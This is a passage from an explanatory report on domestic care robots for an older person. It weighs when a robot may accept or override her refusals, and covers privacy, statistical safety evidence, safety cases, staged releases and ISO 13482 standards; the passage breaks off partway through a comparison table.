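Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in *Granny and the robots* (2012), warn that preventing harm can gradually become authoritarian control. Few people would object if the robot switched off a hob that the owner had forgotten. But it might then stop her from lighting the hob when she seems tired, and eventually keep her out of the kitchen, with each step looking like a small extension of the last. The usual answer to a slippery-slope argument is to set a fixed limit, and a short written list of duties does this better than a general instruction to keep her safe. However, the manufacturer can change the list with a software update, and fear of lawsuits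 will usually push it towards more control.

Professional carers often give safety more weight. In Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing home study, one caregiver said that some residents can't assess the danger of walking back to their rooms alone, and that staff might not be able to find them afterwards. This is a good argument for stopping residents who lack the capacity to make that decision, but it doesn't show that staff may stop residents who have it.

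Relatives can point out that they also bear the consequences. If the owner breaks her hip, her daughter may have to give up work to look after her. The daughter therefore has a strong claim to be heard, and she may refuse to provide care she can't manage. But if her claim were enough to override the owner's refusal, any family could forbid a 50-year-old to ski. Together, these arguments support a robot that freely checks whether a refusal is informed and accepts it if so.

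### The Andersons' medicine reminder

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to calculate when a refusal should stand. In the 2000s they built a program for a single dilemma: a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scored both actions on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Suppose that the owner refuses a tablet because she is confused about the day, and missing it would do her some harm. Illustrative scores might be:

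| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Do good | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Respect her autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The Andersons gave the program four cases with the answers that ethicists considered right. The program searched for a rule about the differences that fitted all four cases, rather than simply adding the differences up. Under the rule it found, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a large benefit. With two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit, there are 18 possible cases, and the health worker tries again in seven of them. A fully autonomous refusal is always accepted. Ethicists agreed with the rule's answers in the 14 cases that the program had not seen.

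The Andersons then used this approach in a medicine reminder, EthEl, and in 2010 on Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor or other overseer entered when each dose was due, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The scores changed as time passed. In the simplest version, the harm after *t* hours is

*h*(*t*) = *H* × *t* / *T*,

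where *H* is the greatest harm and *T* the time it takes to occur. If *H* is 2 and *T* is eight hours, the harm reaches 1 after four hours. If that were the threshold, the robot would then inform the overseer. For a vitamin tablet with *H* = 0, it would never do so on grounds of harm.

The method is easy to inspect, and its strongest response was to tell a human. But someone has to decide beforehand whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is the hardest part of the problem. A doctor can also estimate the harm of a missed dose much more easily than the harm of a hospital stay that the patient dreads. And 18 cases cover only a tiny part of what can happen in a home.

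### What older people, carers and relatives want

Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed people and held focus groups in a nursing home where a robot was meant to remind residents of therapy sessions and take them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before accepting a refusal, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Caregivers and therapists also wanted the robot to alert them to irregular events, such as a refusal, so they could step in.

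The study is small, and skipping therapy is rarely an emergency. Still, the study shows that residents thought their "no" ended the matter, while staff saw it as information they needed. The owner's daughter will probably take the staff's view.

For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80, and then ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. In the experiments, a doctor ordered a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants were more accepting of nurses who respected the refusal than of those who followed the order, and they judged forced medication more harshly when a robot did it. This held whether or not they saw the robot as competent, and whether or not the patient died afterwards. The stories were hypothetical, but the result suggests that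 improving the robot wouldn't be enough to make force acceptable.

In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), however, people saw a nurse or robot that respected the patient's autonomy as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one that put the patient's health first. A manufacturer that relies on customers' trust ratings to design its robot might therefore make it bossier than they would want in practice.

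Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 healthcare workers, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of four kinds of robot and generally rated them positively. On a seven-point scale of ethical acceptability, robots that lift patients into bed and robots that monitor vital signs scored about a third of a point lower than robots that help people walk. Many participants wanted a human to stay in charge. They were sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's care, because patients there may not understand what the robot is and may be frightened. The same could be true of an owner with memory loss who wakes to find a robot beside her bed. The survey covered lifting and monitoring in general, so it doesn't show what participants would think of a robot that overrules someone.

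Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 American adults how much control they would feel over different household robots. Their model predicted the following scores on a five-point scale. The score for the remote operator was calculated from the model's coefficients.

| Who controls the robot | Sense of control |
|---|---|
| The user, by remote control | 3.4 |
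| The robot, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| The robot, as the manufacturer has programmed it | 1.5 |
| A remote operator from outside | 1.4 |

For fetching medicine after surgery, participants overwhelmingly preferred to control the robot themselves. They were all between 18 and 34, so their preferences may differ from those of an 82-year-old who finds a controller difficult to use. Even so, the gap between the two middle rows suggests that it could help to let the owner teach the robot her preferences, including how often it may nag her.

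Research with older people has similar findings. According to *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), many prefer systems that wait to be asked. They also want to be able to switch the system off and to control what healthcare providers learn about them. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants often asked for robotic furniture to get confirmation before moving, but they welcomed unprompted help with routines such as taking medicine. In *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025), participants thought a robot might take more initiative on days when its user was unwell, so the owner may want her robot to behave differently when she has the flu.

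### A ladder of responses

The robot can do many things between obeying the owner in silence and standing in her way. The table orders the robot's responses roughly by how much they interfere with her choice.

| Response | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | "That stool has a cracked leg." | Her general agreement to have the robot. No evidence of incapacity or emergency is needed. |
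| Check and offer another way | "Shall I get the tin for you?" | A serious risk, or a sign that she has missed or misunderstood something. The robot stops once she has answered clearly. |
| Decline to assist | It won't lift her onto the worktop. | Helping would break the limits on harm that the robot itself may cause. It tells her why. |
| Tell someone she has chosen | It informs her daughter that she has missed three doses. | Her earlier consent to this kind of message. Without it, a serious danger and real doubt about her capacity. |
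| Call for urgent help | It phones an ambulance. | Her consent, or an emergency in which she can't answer, or in which strong signs suggest that she can't make this decision. |
| Change her surroundings | It cuts off the stove or locks the pill dispenser. | Her earlier consent and a way to undo it. If she lacks capacity, a person's decision in her best interests. An immediate danger to others also justifies cutting off the stove. |
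| Block her way | It stands in front of the door. | A person's reasonable belief that she lacks capacity now, that blocking is necessary and proportionate, and that nothing milder would work. |

The robot should normally start with the mildest response and move to a stronger one only if the milder one has failed or there is no time for it. When the danger passes, it should return to milder responses. Repetition also counts as interference, because twenty reminders in an hour put pressure on the owner to give in, while a single reminder informs her.

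The robot in this household should never block the owner's way, even with a human's approval, because it tips over so easily that she could bring them both down by pushing past it. It should also never hold her down or force her to take a tablet, since it can't do either safely. The daughter can instead speak to her through the robot and send a neighbour round.

### Choices made in advance

The best time to discuss a refusal is before it happens. On a quiet morning, with her daughter or a nurse present, the owner might decide:

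*If I fall and say no, ask me again after five minutes. If I still can't get up after twenty minutes, ring my daughter. Only ring for an ambulance if I stop making sense or stop answering.*

This is more useful than a setting called "high protection", because it deals with the hospital, which is what she fears. She should also try it out in a drill, so that she hears the robot ring her daughter and knows what she is agreeing to.

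Unlike Dworkin's Odysseus, the owner can change her mind. If she has capacity when she refuses help while on the floor, her present decision should normally replace the earlier one. Her earlier statement can still set the default when it is unclear what she wants. If she lacks capacity, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires carers to consider written statements she made when she had capacity. An advance decision to refuse treatment has a stronger legal status, but it applies to medical treatment, not to a robot's telephone calls.

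She could also give her daughter a lasting power of attorney for personal welfare. Her daughter could then make such decisions, but only when the owner lacks capacity or her daughter reasonably believes that she does. The Act requires an attorney for personal welfare to be an individual aged at least 18, so the owner can't appoint the robot.

### When her daughter pays for the robot

The owner's daughter may well buy the robot, set up the app and pay the monthly fee. That makes her the manufacturer's customer but gives her no authority over her mother. Unless the manufacturer designs the robot to prevent it, whoever has the password will decide what the robot reports and when it nags. Yang and colleagues use the term "robot-mediated paternalism", taken from earlier work, for a robot acting for users' benefit when they may not know about its aim or agree with it.

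The owner should therefore have her own account, with the final say over privacy and reporting for as long as she can make those decisions. Whenever her daughter requests a change, the robot should tell the owner in plain words: "Anna would like me to let her know when you skip breakfast. Is that all right?" Some families will find this awkward, but it would be worse if the owner later discovered a hidden setting.

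She may also not want the robot at all. If she has capacity to decide that, her daughter can't impose it on her, any more than she could impose a lodger. A simple off switch therefore matters, but the monitoring service from the rewritten promise phones when the robot's signal stops. The robot should therefore report when she has switched it off on purpose. Otherwise, her family will mistake each switch-off for a breakdown and press her to leave it on.

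### Monitoring and privacy

A robot can detect a fall in the bathroom only if the owner accepts a sensor there. Zhong and Schmiedel recount a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff considered an older person who asks a robot to stop filming in the bathroom. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to respect the request at once, but the caregivers considered the observation necessary for their work. The researchers responded with software that analyses how a person's joints move and does not store the camera images for the robot's services. Using radar instead of a camera would avoid filming the person.

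Consent to a sensor is not consent to everything that someone could do with its data. In the nursing home, residents wanted their conversations with the robot to stay confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about residents' physical and psychological condition, which could cover a good deal of what an old woman talks about. The owner could instead agree to specific messages:

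| Event | Who finds out | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| She skips a vitamin tablet | Nobody | Nothing |
| She misses three doses of blood-pressure medicine | Her daughter | The number of doses, but not what she said about them |
| She falls and doesn't answer | Her daughter, or the emergency service | The time and room, and a picture if she has agreed to this |
| She asks for a remote operator's help | The operator | Live video of that room until the task is finished |

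If the robot reports every refusal to the owner's daughter, the owner has to explain each one on the phone that evening. To avoid this, she may start taking tablets that make her ill, or lie to the robot. Limiting the reports to a few that she can predict protects her freedom to refuse as well as her privacy.

Memory loss makes consent harder to maintain. The owner may agree to the bathroom sensor in March and be horrified to discover it in June. A light or a small sign on the device would help remind her, and the robot can explain it again whenever she asks. If she objects each time she learns of it, her family should treat that as a refusal, even if she signed a consent form.

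### Visitors who never agreed

Other people in the home, such as the owner's grandson, neighbour or hairdresser, have never accepted the robot's terms, and their privacy matters too. All three relatives in Zhong and Schmiedel's study disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family. If a friend tells the owner about getting divorced, the owner can't consent on the friend's behalf to the robot recording it.

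The robot should introduce itself, show visibly when its camera is on, and offer a visitor mode in which it stores no conversations and sends no video outside the home. It still needs its sensors to avoid running into people, but it can discard those images within seconds. A visitor who objects even to this can ask the owner to send the robot to another room. The owner then loses some of its protection for an hour, while she has company who could help her.

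The owner's refusal carries less weight when the danger is to somebody else. If she leaves a pan of hot oil within the boy's reach, her right to take risks with her own body doesn't cover the risk to him. Mill's principle permits interference here even if she fully understands the danger. The robot can warn everyone in the room, turn off the stove and call his mother. The same applies to a fire in a block of flats, because calling the fire service also protects the neighbours.

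This doesn't give the robot a general power to restrain people. The Mental Capacity Act concerns harm to the person who lacks capacity. Care England's *How does the Mental Capacity Act define restraint?* explains that people who restrain someone to protect others must rely on a common-law defence and act proportionately. The Act's powers can't be used on the boy either, because they don't apply to anyone under 16. If he climbs on the worktop, the robot should tell an adult and keep its arms still.

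### The stool, the tablets and the floor

When the owner climbs on the stool, the robot should tell her about the cracked leg and offer to fetch the tin. If she has heard this and carries on, it should accept her decision and keep at least a metre away, ready to call for help. It mustn't grab her or the stool, because a sudden pull could make her fall. Afterwards it can offer to move the cat food to a lower shelf so that she doesn't need to climb. She might well accept if the robot hasn't scolded her.

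With the tablets, the robot should first ask why she doesn't want them. If she believes she has already taken them, it can show her the dispenser's record. If they make her dizzy, her doctor needs to know, particularly as dizziness can lead to a fall. The robot can offer to arrange a call and ask her once more later in the day to take the tablets, but it should never hide one in her food. After that, it should report missed doses only as she has agreed. A doctor should decide beforehand which medicines are so urgent that a single refusal calls for a conversation the same day.

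The fall is the hardest case, because waiting may be dangerous and the owner can sound calm even when she is confused. The robot should ask whether she hit her head, whether she can get up, and what she wants to happen if she can't. If her answers make sense, it should not call anyone right away. It can offer to call her daughter instead of an ambulance, and ask again after five minutes. If she has agreed to the twenty-minute arrangement and has not withdrawn her agreement, the robot calls her daughter when the time is up.

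If she stops answering, contradicts herself or doesn't know where she is, the robot should call for urgent help despite her earlier refusal. As in Mill's bridge example, there is no time to find out whether she really means it. She could die if the robot fails to call when she needs help. A mistaken call may lead to an unwanted visit, but she can still refuse to go to hospital as long as she has capacity.

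If the owner can't get up and has made no arrangement, but understands her situation and still refuses help, the robot should keep asking. It should tell her plainly that lying there for hours could make her seriously ill, and bring her a blanket if it can drop it within reach without coming close. As long as her answers remain clear, it should not phone for help. Some owners will come to harm because of this rule, and families should know that before they buy the robot.

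## Gathering the evidence that the robot is safe

Families can only accept a rule like that, or any other limit of the robot, if they know how often the robot does what its manufacturer claims. No single test can measure this, because serious failures are rare and every home is different, so the manufacturer has to combine several kinds of evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

There are six ways a manufacturer could support, for example, the claim that the robot will stop before it runs into its owner in the hall.

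| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | The controller always brakes in time for a person it has detected | Whether the sensors detect her |
| Bench test | The brakes stop a 30 kg robot within the stated distance, again and again | What happens on a rug, or when she walks towards it |
| Simulation | Millions of encounters, including some too dangerous to stage | Whether real people, cats and floors behave like the simulated ones |
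| Mock home | The whole robot copes with furniture, clutter and an actor | Homes unlike this one, and people who don't know they are in a test |
| Supervised home trial | It works with real owners in their own homes | Rare failures, and what would have happened if the supervisor hadn't stepped in |
| Records from robots in use | How often rare failures happen | Events that nobody reports; people have also already taken the risk |

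A mathematical proof can cover every case, but only in a model of the home, and trials in a real home can cover only a few cases. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes how a team at the University of York combined model checking, simulation and a mock home to test how an assistive robot plans its routes. The planner treats the home as a network of places joined by paths, each with a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will get through. These probabilities multiply, so a short route of two stretches at 90% each succeeds 81% of the time, while a detour of three stretches at 98% each succeeds 94% of the time. The planner can choose the detour, and before the robot sets off, a model checker calculates the probability that the whole mission will succeed.

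The team then tested a TIAGo robot in a home-like setting and varied how predictably a person moved around it. When the person was harder to predict, the planner chose safer and longer routes. If no route was safe enough, the robot could wait or ask the person to move. Stefanakos reports that the missions succeeded but not how many there were, so readers can't estimate a failure rate from the article.

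A test can also measure the wrong thing. Most benchmarks check only the result, so a mug that arrives on the table counts as a success even if the robot swung it over the owner's lap. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, calls this an "unsafe success" and checks for dangers before, during and after the movement. It tests four trained controllers with an ordinary instruction, a general safety instruction and an instruction about the particular danger. If only the last one helps, the controller can move safely but doesn't recognise the danger by itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, cites another benchmark in which systems noticed hazards but failed to make safe plans.

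### Bench tests for personal care robots

In 2020, ISO published ISO/TR 23482-1, a technical report with test methods for checking a robot against ISO 13482. In one test, the tester checks whether someone could touch live electrical parts. The tester removes every cover that doesn't need a tool or key and puts a jointed artificial finger into each opening, pressing with no more than 1 newton. If the finger doesn't fit, the tester pushes with 20 newtons, and if it then goes in, tries again with the finger bent. There are thinner fingers for robots that children may touch. The tester then connects a resistor between each part the finger can reach and earth, or another reference point, and measures the voltage or current. The resistor is normally 2,000 ohms, or 500 if the robot will work in humid conditions. The tester repeats the test on a robot with a lifetime of wear, because a broken cable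 or cover may expose other parts.

A noise test measures the loudest sound that reaches someone 1 m away as the robot drives past. It checks for hazardous noise, so a robot could pass even if its motors are too loud for the owner to hear its questions. In a collision test, the tester may disconnect the obstacle sensor so that the robot hits its target. A dummy replaces the person wherever possible. Other tests cover the distance the robot needs for a protective stop, its stability on slopes and steps, and what it does when it loses contact with a wireless control.

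Unless a test requires otherwise, the robot is fully charged, has passed its self-tests and drives on a surface with a friction coefficient between 0.75 and 1.0. Braking at 2 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 2/9.8 ≈ 0.2, but a soapy kitchen floor may provide less, so the manufacturer would also need the report's separate test for slippery surroundings.

The report contains little about wrong decisions made by a robot that is working properly. Its chapter on autonomous decisions is about one page long and lists one test, for identifying objects, while its chapter on stability while driving is about twelve. The manufacturer also chooses which tests to run, based on its own risk assessment. ISO advises using the methods with care because few people had used or evaluated them when it published them, and there were too few test facilities for formal comparisons between laboratories. According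 to Robotics Center (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee sees a similar problem in the revision of ISO 13482, which does not propose testing methods for the complexities of people and robots working together.

### How many hours without an injury?

Suppose that the robot causes a particular harm at a constant rate of *r* times an hour. The chance of seeing no such harm in *T* hours is

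e^(−*rT*).

If a robot causes harm at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing no harm in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After 3/*r* hours without a harm, the manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between performance levels d and e, that takes 3 × 10⁷ hours. A thousand robots running 10 hours a day accumulate 3.65 million hours a year, so they would need about eight years.

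| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours needed with no harm | Time for 1,000 robots | Time if one harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3 days | 5 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 month | 7 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10 months | 16 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 8 years | 13 years |

The evidence still counts after one harm, but the hours needed rise from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*. The last column assumes that the robot stays the same. If engineers fix the fault, they have to show that the new version's rate is low too.

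A larger fleet collects the hours faster. 1X (2026) announced a factory in California that can build 10,000 NEOs a year. If 10,000 robots each ran for 10 hours a day, they would collect 30 million hours in about ten months. But their owners would be exposed to the risk while the company was still measuring it.

Unreported harms also weaken the claim. If the manufacturer hears about only half of all harms, it needs twice as many hours of operation to support the same claim. The owner may not remember how she got a bruise, so the robot should record every unexpected contact and its force.

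### How many rescues without a miss?

The strength of the evidence for the protective duty depends on the number of emergencies rather than the number of hours. The 59 staged falls in the rewritten promise were enough to show a success rate of 95%. By the same calculation, showing 99% takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%. If one trial fails, it takes 473 trials in total.

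The 299 trials also have to differ from each other. If one actor drops onto the same mat 299 times, the trials mostly repeat one test. Suppose the manufacturer instead stages 10 falls in each of 30 homes, and results within a home have a correlation of 0.3 because the lighting and furniture stay the same. A standard correction for grouped data divides the 300 trials by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so they are equivalent to about 81 independent trials. Even with no failures, 81 trials support a success rate of only about 96%. Testing in more homes would help much more than repeating falls in the same ones.

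Real falls are better evidence but slow to collect. If the owner falls twice a year, 299 falls in her home would take 150 years. A thousand similar homes would have that many in about eight weeks. The manufacturer must also find the falls the robot missed, which its own records can't show. In the Japanese trial of ceiling cameras, researchers watched all the video to count missed falls. Most families would refuse that, so the manufacturer could phone them every week and compare their answers with the robot's log. The calls would still miss some falls, because an owner with memory loss may forget one.

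### When the count no longer applies

The hours are evidence only about one version of the robot in one range of homes. If the manufacturer updates the learned controller every month, 1,000 robots collect only about 300,000 hours with each version. That is enough to rule out a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is a hundred times higher than 10⁻⁷, and running the robots for more years doesn't lower this limit. An update that improves how the robot folds towels may also change how it reaches past a person, because one network controls both movements.

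When the manufacturer updates the robot's model, it can keep some of its safety evidence if it has separated the robot's parts. For example, tests of an independent controller that limits force and speed remain valid if the update can't alter that controller. Engineers can also run the new model on old camera recordings and look for dangerous choices. But each recording shows only what happened after the old model moved, so once the new model chooses a different movement, the engineers need a simulator or a real test to see what would happen next.

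A new kind of home causes a similar problem. Suppose that a fleet has run for 30 million hours without a serious injury, but small children were present for only 2% of that time. Those 600,000 hours rule out only an injury rate above 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is fifty times the limit for the whole fleet. The robot could be unsafe for small children even if its average record is excellent. A manufacturer should therefore publish its hours separately for homes with children, pets and frail people, as well as for each software version.

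### A safety case for a cup of tea

A safety case joins such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains the Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw a safety case as a diagram. Claims are called goals, and strategies break them down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The diagram also states the context, the assumptions and the reasons for accepting each step.

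The University of York publishes two guides. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers learned components, such as the network that distinguishes a full mug from an empty one. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system in its surroundings. The robot's safety case can include the one made for the network.

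SACE starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, and divides this into safety inside and outside the operating conditions. For safety outside them, the developer has to show that the robot detects when it is leaving those conditions, makes the transition safely and has a plan for keeping the risk low. The guidance also requires a separate argument wherever the safety case depends on something uncertain, such as whether the list of hazards is complete. But it assumes that someone has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means, and its methods cover only the work before the robot goes into use.

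A small safety case for hot drinks might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot does not spill hot liquid on the owner. To be cautious, the case counts any leak as a failure and allows fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries. |
| Conditions | The robot carries a half-full mug with a closed lid to a table in the living room or kitchen. Elsewhere, it doesn't carry hot drinks. |
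| Argument | A leak needs two failures at once: the robot tips or drops the mug, and the lid doesn't hold. If each has a chance below 1 in 100, both together have a chance below 1 in 10,000. |
| Evidence | 299 varied deliveries without a tip or drop, some with a sudden stop; 299 drops of a closed mug without a leak; a proof that the controller never opens the gripper until a sensor detects that the mug is resting on something. |
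| Assumptions | The lid is on, it is no more worn than the ones tested, and a fall that the robot causes is no harder on the lid than the test drops. |
| Strongest objection | She dislikes drinking through a lid, so she takes it off and then asks the robot to carry the mug to the sofa. |

Testing the claim directly would take about 30,000 deliveries without a leak. Treating the robot and the lid as two separate barriers reduces this to 598 tests. This lowers the overall confidence slightly, because each half has 95% confidence and the two together can guarantee only about 90%.

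The objection is serious because a missing lid removes one barrier completely. If the lid is off in 1 delivery in 20, the limit on leaks rises from 1 in 10,000 deliveries to about 1 in 1,700. The robot could check a switch in the lid before lifting the mug, but the manufacturer would then need evidence that the switch works. If the robot refuses to carry an open mug, the owner might carry it herself while holding on to the furniture, so the robot should offer to put the lid back on.

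Even the original limit may be too high for a fleet. At three hot drinks a day, it permits about one leak every nine years in the owner's home, but about 11,000 a year across 100,000 homes. Most leaks would miss the owner, and serving the tea less hot would reduce the harm from the rest.

Published studies of assistive robots cover parts of such a safety case. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, from the University of the West of England, warns that established methods of hazard analysis, including STPA, may not fully cover close physical help at a reasonable cost, because people's positions and behaviour vary so much. The University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* describes CHIRON, a ceiling-mounted prototype that helps frail older adults. The project uses it to investigate safety and regulation in ordinary homes. A ceiling-mounted robot can't topple onto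 its user, so its manufacturer wouldn't have to address that hazard in the safety case.

### Releasing the robot in stages

A manufacturer can't collect all the evidence before the first sale, but it can limit how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak. The table shows one possible plan, assuming 10 hours of use a day and no serious harm in any stage.

| Stage | Homes and tasks | Hours in this stage | Rate ruled out, per hour |
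|---|---|---|---|
| Staff homes | 20 homes for three months; fetching light objects, with a trained person in the room | 18,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Known homes | 200 homes that staff have inspected, for six months; more chores, under remote supervision | 360,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Frail owners | 2,000 homes for one year; reminders and cold drinks first, then hot ones | 7.3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Wider use | 10,000 homes for one year | 36.5 million | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

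When the 2,000 frail owners join, the evidence rules out only serious injury rates above 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At that rate, their robots would cause about 60 serious injuries in the first year. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody would know yet, so at this stage the manufacturer should rely on low force, low speed and a short list of tasks.

In the supervised stages, each time a person steps in to prevent harm should count as a failure of the robot. Otherwise a robot could appear safe only because its supervisor was alert.

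The manufacturer should decide before the release what counts as an incident and which incidents stop the rollout. One scald might be enough, or three contacts above the force limit. Incident reports should also include near misses, because they are more common than injuries and can reveal the same fault earlier. The scoping review *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) describes an analysis of 303 reports of accidents involving people and robots. The analysis found seven recurring patterns, including unexpected activation and errors in sensor signals. A single family would be unlikely to recognise such a pattern.

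An update should go through similar stages, reaching a few robots before the rest. Each robot should keep the previous version so that the manufacturer can quickly return to it. The evidence gathered for that version then applies again, provided that the homes and tasks are still the same. The robot should install or reverse an update only when it is parked with empty hands. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* warns that attackers could use an update to switch off collision avoidance. It recommends encrypting and signing updates, and checking the software every time the robot starts.

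### What the makers have published

By late 2026, the makers of home humanoids had published more about what their robots can do than about how safely they do it. For example, in its trial in 30 homes, Figure counted finished chores but not collisions.

1X said in April 2026 that the first NEOs from its factory would go to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and that it planned to start shipping to customers later that year, which is a sensible order. In the same announcement, 1X promises "the world's safest, most reliable humanoid robots" and says that making important parts in-house leads to higher safety standards. In-house production may improve quality, but it doesn't measure how safe the robot is. Failure First's *1X Technologies*, a profile last checked in March 2026, found no public safety white paper from the company. This is weak evidence about late 2026, since 1X may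 have published one since or may share its results only with test laboratories.

Some of the public information about failures comes from journalists, such as Fortune's (2025) report that NEO sometimes falls over. A rate of falls per 1,000 hours would be much more useful, especially if it included how many happened near a person. According to BGR, 1X's chief executive described the first shipments as an experimental process in which customers help the robots learn. Anyone who takes part should know what the company is measuring and what result would make it end the experiment.

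Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* reports that robots from the US company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory. Hours in a cage may show that the joints last, but not that the robot is safe beside a person. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles rare and confusing situations. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from every failure. Cass's job gives him an interest in saying so, but a family can still reasonably ask a maker to show how one reported failure led to a tested change.

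### Where the research is thin

Independent research provides only some of the missing evidence. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* found 3,973 records in three databases and selected 121 peer-reviewed studies of humanoid safety published from 2021 to October 2025. Fifty appeared in 2025, compared with ten in 2021. Physical safety was the most common topic, followed by ethical and social questions. Fewer studies covered cybersecurity and software reliability, or standards and regulation.

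Even the work on physical safety often measures a component's performance rather than injuries. One method in the review detects and classifies physical contact in under 20 milliseconds with 99.6% accuracy. If the owner's robot touched people or objects 100 times a day and were as accurate at home, it would misjudge a contact about once every two and a half days. The result doesn't show how many of those mistakes would hurt her.

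Another study in the review tested a small AI chip running learned control software. The researchers bombarded the chip with neutrons to imitate years of natural radiation. Its error rate was up to 18 times what international reliability standards allow. Many faults stopped the software or produced wrong outputs, such as an incorrect speed. A manufacturer that tested the learned model but not the chip it runs on would miss these faults.

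The review also cites an earlier survey of studies in which people and robots worked together. More than half of those studies named no safety standard, and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures during their experiments. According to another paper it cites, benchmarks for humanoids largely overlook safety. These gaps make it hard to compare two robots, even when both have done well in published tests.

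The review did not assess the quality of the 121 studies, and it included only work in English. Companies do much of their safety research privately, according to the review. They may have better evidence than the journals contain, but the owner's family can't check it.

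## What existing standards and laws require

Families can't inspect a company's private test results, but standards can set out which tests the company should run, and the law can make it pay if its robot injures someone. Neither standards nor the law yet requires a home robot to protect its owner.

### Standards, laws and certificates

A standard is a document in which experts agree how to make, test or manage something. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies and has no power over manufacturers. Its committees draft a text, and the national bodies vote on it. According to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2025), at least 75% of the bodies that vote must approve the draft, and the final draft must pass a second vote under the same rule. Countries can then adopt the standard as their own. Britain publishes ISO 13482 as BS EN ISO 13482, and BSI's *Robots at your service*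 explains it to consumers.

Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. In practice, a company has to comply once its customers or a regulator ask for certification, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, making it a "harmonised standard", authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may use other methods, but then it has to show for itself that the product meets those requirements.

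ISO doesn't certify products. A manufacturer can declare that its robot meets a standard, or pay a testing company to check. The resulting certificate covers one model in the version tested, and sometimes only part of the standard. In February 2026, the testing company SGS (2026) confirmed that an industrial arm from the Chinese manufacturer DOBOT met the cybersecurity elements of ISO 10218-1. The press release accurately calls this an "ISO 10218 cybersecurity certification", but a buyer who noticed only the number might think SGS had also tested how hard the arm can hit someone. The owner's family should ask which clauses the certificate covers, which software version the laboratory tested, and whether the intended users include people as frail as she is.

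Several robots are certified to ISO 13482. Panasonic obtained a certificate in 2014 for Resyone, a bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair. Cyberdyne has certificates for versions of its HAL exoskeleton, Honda for its walking assist device, and Samsung for GEMS Hip, which people wear around the waist to help them walk. None of these is a two-armed robot that takes spoken requests. Each does one job, so a laboratory can test most of what it will do.

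South Korea may be the first country to certify a humanoid robot. In November 2026, LG signed an agreement with the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, a public body, and plans to seek a pilot safety certificate for humanoids such as its CLOiD, according to 이's *LG전자, 로봇산업진흥원과 휴머노이드 로봇 품질 평가체계 만든다*. LG will also help build the institute's assessment system. Manufacturers are normally involved in such work because they have much of the expertise, but LG would be helping to design the assessment of its own robots.

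### ISO 13482 and its revision

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 applies until the second edition comes out. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the second edition between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in June 2026.

ISO's 2024 draft makes these main changes:

| Subject | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
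|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | Personal care robots | Service robots for personal and professional use |
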